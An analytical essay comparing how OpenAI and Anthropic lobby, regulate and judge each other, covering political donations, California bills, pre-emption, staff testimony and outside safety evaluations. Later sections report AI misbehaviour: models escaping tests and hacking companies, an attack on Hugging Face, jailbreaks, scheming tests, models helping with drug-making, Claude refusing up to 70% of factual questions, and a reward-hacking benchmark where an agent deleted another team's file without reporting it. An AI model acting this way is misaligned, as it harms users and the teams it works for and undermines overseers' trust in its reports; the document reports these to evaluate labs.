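OpenAI has criticised lobbying methods in more general terms. In the week of Anthropic's first donation, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not give to super PACs or nonprofits like Public First Action. He told Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending and that the issue should be above partisan politics. In June, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) added that the company had no employee-funded PAC, and that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid "astroturfing"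 (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set up an employee-funded PAC in April, with contributions legally limited to $5,000 per person per year. So OpenAI was setting itself apart from Anthropic, but it named only Leading the Future, and it had good reason to. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that days later Build American AI, an ally of OpenAI's president, admitted that an outside vendor had run anonymous fake accounts on X, which broke the standard OpenAI had published.

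How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on how separate it was from those allies. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, though OpenAI says he has no current role. In May the director of Build American AI told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company ever gave money. The director may have been counting Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, which OpenAI says people should not do.

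The same rule about personal donations has to apply to both labs. If Brockman's $25 million doesn't count as OpenAI's money, Amodei's $1 million doesn't count as Anthropic's. If an executive's donation does count as his company's, then OpenAI can't claim to have stayed out of the elections, and Anthropic can't claim that none of its money went to candidates.

Brockman himself became less supportive of Leading the Future. In May, he said he disagreed with some of its spending decisions, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The network had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but in June he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so because it had become a distraction for the company. He did not renounce the network's aim in either remark. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His criticism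 applied to both camps, but it was about results, not whether the spending was right or wrong.

Donations suggest that employees divided more by their views on policy than by employer. According to Mission Local, 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores a total of $254,000, and two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 to a different group that favours regulation. The two OpenAI employees were therefore on the same side as Anthropic's and opposed to their own president. But people who make large political donations are unusual, so their choices are weak evidence of what the thousands who gave nothing think.

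The Campaign Legal Center, an outside watchdog that wants less money in politics, condemns both camps for their spending. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and treats donations from Anthropic and from Leading the Future's backers as parts of one attempt to buy influence. (The report lists OpenAI among the donors, which conflicts with OpenAI's account.) The Center also faulted one side separately, in a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs concealed who they were paying by sending over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026). An Anthropic employee could consistently condemn that practice without condemning all political spending.

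### California's bills and the charge of regulatory capture

Labs also lobby by writing to legislators, and they have done so in almost identical ways. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said Congress should regulate such risks instead. Anthropic first asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

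A milder bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to let labs comply by following federal or European arrangements.

An Anthropic employee who accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken SB 1047 has to admit that Anthropic also weakened it. She can point out that Anthropic accepted the amended bill while OpenAI still opposed it. That difference is relevant, but it concerns how much regulation each lab would accept, and both labs used letters and meetings to try to get a law they preferred.

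In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge the next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. He said people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that lawmakers would regulate open models out of existence.

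In reply to the first accusation, Amodei said that Anthropic preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had backed SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He noted that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also thought harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, which sells its models to thousands of them.

This answers the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small competitors, but a law can also favour one large company over another. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and detailed system cards in 2025, so it had to do little new work to comply with SB 53. A lab like xAI, which had just released Grok 4 without a system card, had to do more. Still, a company that adopts a good practice early always benefits somewhat when the law makes others follow. That benefit alone does not prove capture, since a company can sincerely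 support a rule it already obeys.

Sacks and LeCun objected to both the aim and the means, since "fear-mongering" is a claim about dishonest persuasion. Sacks did not work for a lab, but LeCun worked for Meta, which had its own interest in keeping open models unregulated. His remark shows a double standard only if he excused the same method when Meta used it. If frightening, self-serving arguments are evidence of bad faith, the same standard applies to OpenAI's warnings about China. According to The Spokesman-Review, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against state safety rules by arguing that the rules could put the United States at risk in its technology race with China.

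OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's position. In 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, then withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. According to Transformer, OpenAI suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could set the standard for federal law. Anyone who calls Anthropic's support for SB 53 regulatory capture should say the same of OpenAI's later support. Sacks made his accusation before OpenAI changed course, so it doesn't show whether he would have treated the two companies alike.

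By October 2026, Altman's criticism of Anthropic's policies focused more on their aim. He told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on AI rules, and that some people thought AI so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains. He said he understood this view but considered it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that its proposed rules applied only to the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Altman's tone was more respectful than in April, when he talked about fear-based marketing. But Anthropic had publicly proposed that every frontier lab should test its models and submit them to independent evaluation. Altman was rejecting something more extreme, and exaggerating a rival's position makes it easier to condemn, even without questioning the rival's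 motives.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Calvin's, which had campaigned for SB 53. One of OpenAI's own employees objected publicly. Anthropic is not known to have done the same, so its employees could condemn the subpoenas without having to explain away a similar act by their own lab.

### Overriding state law

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Labs generally dislike following 50 sets of rules, but pre-emption can replace strict state laws with weak national ones or none. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to free AI companies from many state rules. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm later spent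 $10 million on a campaign for pre-emption.

Amodei wrote in the same article that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws, so he did not object to pre-emption as such. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Public First Action, which it was funding, opposed pre-emption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". This criterion is clear, and Anthropic announced it before its own proposal became public.

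The test came on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
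- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would examine labs and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- The bill would override some state AI laws.

Whether the draft satisfies Anthropic's criterion depends on the comparison. SB 53 mainly requires labs to publish information, and the draft would add outside evaluation and a federal power to stop a release. But the word "imminent" could make that power hard to use. Suppose tests show that a model would give a skilled terrorist substantial help with a biological weapon, but nobody knows of a terrorist trying to make one. A lab's lawyers could argue that the risk is serious but not imminent, and a state that wanted to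 act sooner might no longer be allowed to.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. It seemed to him that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

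Much of the anger came from Anthropic's natural allies. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". The critics included Bores, whom the Anthropic-funded network had spent millions supporting. This looks like the severity people sometimes show towards their own side when it breaks a rule central to the group. Many of these advocates had expected OpenAI to seek pre-emption but had trusted Anthropic to resist it, so they may have judged Anthropic more harshly than they would have judged OpenAI for the same text.

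Anthropic's explanations changed. At first a spokesperson said that the draft represented "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, then said that policymakers had wanted to see the ideas as legislative text, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so an opening offer this weak was a bad sign in itself. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, and Amodei accepted in his October reply to Calvin that the company could have handled it better.

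On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes, but said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that the draft represented Anthropic's proposals, unless the team changed the substance of those proposals when it turned them into legal language. It also blames a failure of process rather than Anthropic's policy goals. OpenAI's leaders had used a similar defence when they distanced themselves from Leading the Future's tactics. The defence is weaker for Anthropic because its own employees wrote the draft, whereas Leading the Future is an outside group.

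Anthropic did not clearly apply a double standard on pre-emption. It had opposed overriding state laws with nothing offered in return, and its draft did offer something, though critics thought it too little. The secrecy is more awkward, because Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of supporting regulation in public and undermining it in private, and Anthropic's critics could now say much the same about Anthropic. Its defence is that it had published the underlying framework in June, and that lobbyists often show drafts to legislators privately. An Anthropic employee who accepts that defence should also accept it from OpenAI when OpenAI's private proposals are weaker than its public statements suggest.

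### Selling chips abroad

Labs have condemned each other least over export controls. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chips and chip-making equipment, and it argues that the American lead in AI is tenuous and that authoritarian governments would misuse the technology. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but he was criticizing the policy of allowing the sales, not a rival lab.

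OpenAI has been less firm. Altman said in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls would not work, because China could find ways round them. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was dropping its support for the controls. Yet Altman has also long described AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*). The two companies therefore both fear authoritarian AI but disagree about whether restricting chips is a good response.

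Each company's position also suits its business. Tighter controls hold back Chinese labs, which compete with both companies. But OpenAI is building data centres abroad with partners, which looser controls make easier, and one of them, in Abu Dhabi, depends on American export licences. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips and a leading opponent of the controls, has backed both labs. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. This gave Amodei a commercial reason to keep quiet, but he made his comparison with nuclear weapons two months later.

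A commercial motive therefore doesn't show which company is sincere, and mentioning it for only one of them would be a double standard. An OpenAI employee who says that Anthropic supports export controls to hold back its competitors should also consider what OpenAI gains from selling AI around the world. But neither company has prominently accused the other of acting from commercial motives over chips. Both have lobbied the same government by ordinary means, and they disagree publicly about what the policy would achieve. On this evidence, neither is applying a double standard to the other over export controls.

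## What lab staff say about their own employer

Most of the public statements about releases, scaling and lobbying came from executives, lobbyists and press officers. Other employees have less reason to speak for the company, so their opinions should be better evidence of what people inside a lab believe. But no published survey asks lab staff to rate both their own lab and its rivals, so nobody has the four ratings that the crossed test needs. The available evidence is a few surveys with narrower questions, some open letters, and remarks by a few people who chose to speak.

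### Surveys with narrower questions

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections, runs an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks which concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company handles those who do. The initiative has promised a report but does not appear to have published one.

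AIWI's survey would not measure a double standard, because staff describe only their own lab and don't have to name it. Take two invented labs, Alder and Birch. If Alder's staff reported fewer problems than Birch's, Alder might have fewer problems or more forgiving staff. AIWI tells participants "We do not compare or rank companies", so they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This is a sensible way to get honest answers, but a wary engineer might notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata, then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors.

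*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of people who work in AI, compared answers by employer, though nobody rated a competitor. It had 67 respondents from Google DeepMind, 42 from the rest of Google and 30 from Apple. DeepMind's staff gave slightly fewer unfavourable answers about their workplace than other respondents did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

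In a third survey, GovAI's *New Survey* (2023), 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society said how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. The survey didn't ask which labs met these standards. A researcher could build on it by asking Alder's staff which precautions are essential, and asking them months later about releases by Alder and Birch that each lacked one. Anyone who then excused only Alder would be breaking a rule she had endorsed before she knew which lab it would count against.

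### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison reported 1,324 signatures.

The letter attributes the danger to circumstances, namely the intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. If group-serving attribution were at work, Anthropic's staff would explain Anthropic's haste this way but blame OpenAI's on its character, and OpenAI's staff would do the reverse. Instead, hundreds of people from each company signed a letter that gives the same excuse for everyone.

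Their individual comments were similarly even-handed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved all 70 that were public on the first day, and 68 of them criticised no particular lab. In one of the other two, Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". In the other, Walker Smith of Meta called the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face a clear warning. But he described it as unintentional and concluded that "we aren't yet prepared", so he doesn't seem to have been targeting a rival.

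This is weaker evidence against a double standard than it might seem. People who want signatures from every lab have to avoid blaming any of them, and someone who thinks a rival is reckless has an extra reason to sign a letter that might restrain it. Staff also didn't have to defy their employers to sign, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it. Still, five of the 70 commenters were anonymous and could have criticised a lab at little risk, but none did.

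The signatories were also a small minority. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The last figure is doubtful because the signatories came from all over Google, including its cloud business, while the employee total appears to cover only DeepMind. The higher share at Anthropic may mean that its staff worry more, or only that people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed.

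The signatories also agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

### Employees who criticised their own lab

Staff had made a more confrontational appeal in June 2024, when thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about dangers from AI. They said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Their demands applied to every lab, though most of their experience was at OpenAI.

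In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed it. He wrote that this "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by commenting. He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. But he didn't oppose OpenAI on everything. He still worked there nine months later, when he signed the July letter and added that he hoped any new controls on AI would not be excessive.

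Achiam's criticism is good evidence that a loyal employee can condemn his own lab while he still has something to lose. He appealed to OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, so his reaction also resembles the black sheep effect, in which people judge their own side harshly. But no rival had done anything similar, so we can't tell whether he would have judged Anthropic more or less harshly.

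ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes two researchers who criticised their employers as they left in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company an incentive to manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values governed its actions.

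Hitzig objected to the same plans that Anthropic was attacking that month in its Super Bowl advertisements. Altman called the advertisements "clearly dishonest", but Hitzig considered the plans dangerous, so at least one of OpenAI's own researchers shared its rival's concern.

### Jacob Coxon and the replies to him

Jacob Coxon is the most useful witness because he judged two of his own employers at once. He spent about three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

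He faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

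Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't believe it was currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He complained that competition would eventually force even a careful company to take greater risks. Ranking one lab above another is consistent with thinking that both fall below an acceptable standard.

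His finances make a bias towards Anthropic less likely. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He ranked OpenAI lower even though he had a financial reason to favour it.

Two people still at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who had criticised xAI's release of Grok 4 the year before, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. He also wrote that models "from multiple developers", including Anthropic, had broken out of their tests and hacked companies.

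Neither of them agreed that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Their warnings about extinction also carried little risk for them, since Anthropic itself regularly says that AI could be catastrophic, and Altman had called such talk marketing. Hubinger made a more awkward admission when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and probably didn't want him to say this.

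Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He was crediting his colleagues with good intentions and blaming their lack of a plan on the difficulty of the problem, and he may well be right. OpenAI has no complete plan for superintelligence either, and its staff could also say that they are trying their best. Hubinger would be applying a double standard only if he rejected that excuse from them, and he did not mention OpenAI's efforts in his reply to Coxon.

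### Trusting only one's own lab

The best testimony that labs apply a double standard comes from Coxon, who describes Anthropic's staff as trusting no rival to be as responsible as they are. If he is right, ordinary employees as well as chief executives argue that rivals would be worse. Marks similarly wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

But Coxon himself thought Anthropic was much more responsible than OpenAI, so by his own account his colleagues were partly right. Their belief becomes a bias where it goes beyond the evidence. Coxon tentatively suggested that it did, telling Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe" an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Such paranoia can help to justify pressing ahead. This is one man's impression after four months, though he was well placed to notice if people at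 Anthropic described OpenAI in ways that didn't match what he had seen there.

The Next Web concludes the episode exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because everyone believes that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. A lab can be in a trap and also apply a double standard. If OpenAI's staff worry more than Anthropic's staff think they do, Anthropic partly created the trap itself, as in the perceptual dilemma Plous described between the superpowers. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter, which is some evidence that they worry.

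Staff posts that praise an employer's act and criticise a rival's similar one are hard to find. One post about advertising comes close. OpenAI and Anthropic both bought Super Bowl advertisements in February 2026, and Daniel Steigman, who works on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that he much preferred OpenAI's "positive outlook on AI" to Anthropic's "negative one". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted this and called it a fundamental difference between the companies, according to *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026).

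Anthropic's advertisements, though, had titles such as "Betrayal" and mocked the idea of advertising in chatbots, while OpenAI's celebrated people who build things with AI. Anyone who dislikes negative advertising could have agreed with Steigman without working for OpenAI. His post shows loyalty, but it would show a double standard only if he had also defended a mocking advertisement by OpenAI.

### People who changed labs

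If working for a lab changes people's standards, their judgements should shift when they change labs. Coxon preferred Anthropic, which he had joined more recently, to OpenAI. Working there may have changed his standards, but he may also have joined because he already thought Anthropic more responsible, or learned that it was once he could compare the two. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what he thought of Anthropic while he was still at OpenAI, and his remarks in September don't show that.

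The timing is clearer in Jan Leike's case. He led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence until May 2024, when he resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later the same month. He had formed this view of OpenAI before he started at Anthropic, so working there can't have caused it, though he may already have been planning the move.

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the same move three months later. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research and that he wanted to concentrate on it himself. Two senior people who left for the same rival in the same year therefore gave nearly opposite accounts of how seriously OpenAI took safety. They had done different jobs there, and Schulman may have been polite to former colleagues, but joining a rival did not lead him to criticise OpenAI publicly.

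Three people are far too few to show a general pattern, and none of them judged the same decision both before and after moving. A study that made this comparison could include many more people. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. A researcher would also need to recruit people who left Anthropic for these labs, since those who joined Anthropic may have shared a low opinion of OpenAI before they moved.

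### How the record misleads

Employees can usually criticise a rival more safely than their own lab. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that staff may censor themselves because of confidentiality agreements, legal risks, or a rising company valuation that benefits everyone who works there. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, according to The Information. Someone who signed could criticise Anthropic freely but might have lost those shares for criticising OpenAI.

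Such pressures make a double standard look larger than it is. Suppose 200 of Alder's employees think their lab handled a release badly, and 200 think Birch handled a similar one badly. If one in ten of Birch's critics says so publicly but only one in fifty of Alder's does, outsiders hear 20 complaints about Birch and four about Alder, even though equal numbers of Alder's staff disapprove of each release.

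Leavers with grievances have the opposite effect. If ten people leave Alder after disputes with their managers and then criticise its release, outsiders hear 14 complaints about Alder and 20 about Birch. The staff then look almost impartial, even if many of them favour Alder and the leavers' complaints are hiding it. A complaint from someone with a grievance is less representative of the people who stayed, but it may still be true, and the grievance may have come from raising a real problem.

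People who speak publicly are also unusual in other ways. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher". His view of the risks may have been common, but his decision to give up his shares and leave the industry was unusual. Resignations like his attract so much attention that they make staff seem more critical of their own labs than they are. Enthusiasts such as Steigman have the opposite effect by making colleagues with no strong opinion about the rival seem more partisan than they are, and nobody knows which effect distorts the record more.

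Finally, people tend to work for labs they already trust, which would affect even a perfectly anonymous survey. Imagine that Alder and Birch each employ 100 engineers, and that at both labs half the engineers think Alder is more responsible and half think Birch is. Then 30 of the Birch engineers who prefer Alder move to Alder. Now 80 of Alder's 130 engineers prefer Alder, and 50 of Birch's remaining 70 prefer Birch. The crossed test would show favouritism at both labs, although no engineer had changed her mind or judged the two labs by different standards.

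## Whether the labs differ enough to earn different verdicts

If Alder really is more careful than Birch, the 30 engineers who moved there were right to think highly of it, not biased. Real labs may differ in the same way. An employee who judges a rival more harshly than her own lab is being fair if the rival's conduct is worse by about as much as her verdicts differ. Checking this requires evidence from outside her lab, which is scarce because most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the companies that build them.

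### When two labs tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some external safeguards on their models so that the tests would show how the models themselves tended to behave. The exercise resembled the crossed test, except that the labs measured model behaviour instead of asking staff for opinions.

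| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) | o3 and o4-mini generally did better than Claude |
| Answering factual questions without inventing things | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
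| Scheming in invented scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Anthropic's results were also mixed. According to a summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, but OpenAI's other three models behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially by helping with misuse. That help included detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither lab found a seriously misaligned model.

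Each lab reported that a rival's model had beaten one of its own on tests the lab had designed, and neither was clearly harsher on the other's models. OpenAI came closest to favouring itself on the factual questions. It credited Claude with recognising uncertainty but complained that Claude's many refusals made it less useful. A lab that considered false answers worse than missing ones could have concluded from the same results that Claude did better.

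A lab's own tests can favor its models if it has already trained them to avoid the problems the tests look for, or favor a rival's models if it built the tests around its own models' known weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude difficult prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledged the second kind of bias here and said that Claude's good result was therefore to be expected.

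As another precaution, OpenAI left out tests that depended on a type of message the two companies structure differently. In one jailbreak scenario, mistakes by its automatic grader had made Claude look worse, and OpenAI reported that Claude performed about as well as o3 once it allowed for them. It also warned readers against making "sweeping claims" based on the results.

Each lab had reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. Researchers cooperating on an exercise may also be fairer than executives competing for customers. But the exercise shows that people at rival labs can apply the same test to both labs and publish results that embarrass their own.

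OpenAI answered some of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime. That was reasonable, provided OpenAI's staff also allow for improvements in newer Claude models. Both labs have since replaced every model in the exercise several times, so its results don't show which lab is more careful now.

### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The experts graded each domain against an absolute standard and weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Its two-page summary gives the results on the American scale,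 where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
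| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Anthropic led in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI scored higher for its wider range of tests and its use of outside testers. Anthropic's overall lead was less than half a grade over OpenAI but two full grades over xAI. These results give staff at the top three labs some grounds for judging xAI more severely than they judge one another, as Barak and Marks did in the dispute over Grok 4's missing system card. But xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh in this one, so a verdict on a rival can soon become outdated.

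The grades don't justify any lab in singling out a rival for broken promises. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

The choice of indicators probably helps Anthropic. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing, and Anthropic publishes a lot. A lab that tested its models thoroughly but said little about it would score badly. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to its list of announcements. It therefore probably prefers a lab that asks for regulation to one that hopes to make AI safe through wide access and competition.

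The institute relies on donations. The largest came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, but his company still received an F. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The outside reviewers set the grades, but they have connections too. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which employs Calvin and has clashed with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

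A single biased reviewer probably couldn't have created Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. If six of the seven reviewers had rated the two companies equally, the seventh would have had to rate Anthropic 2.7 points higher to produce the average gap of 0.38. An outlook shared by all seven is harder to rule out as the cause.

The scores also don't certify how safely particular models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The reviewers had evidence only up to June 3, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before either lab delayed its training.

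### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan tests models rather than grading companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including one for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

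| Model | Lab | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

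OpenAI did better than Anthropic on the tracker but worse on the index. Google's position on the tracker depends on which of its models you look at. Neon cheated about twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok. Google's critics could accurately cite Flash's result, and its defenders could accurately cite Neon's.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models may be due to chance. The design implies at least 125 runs per model. If Gray Swan ran each model only 125 times, Astra cheated once and Fable about five times, and two models with the same tendency to cheat would differ by that much about one time in five. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference between either of them and Grok 4.7.

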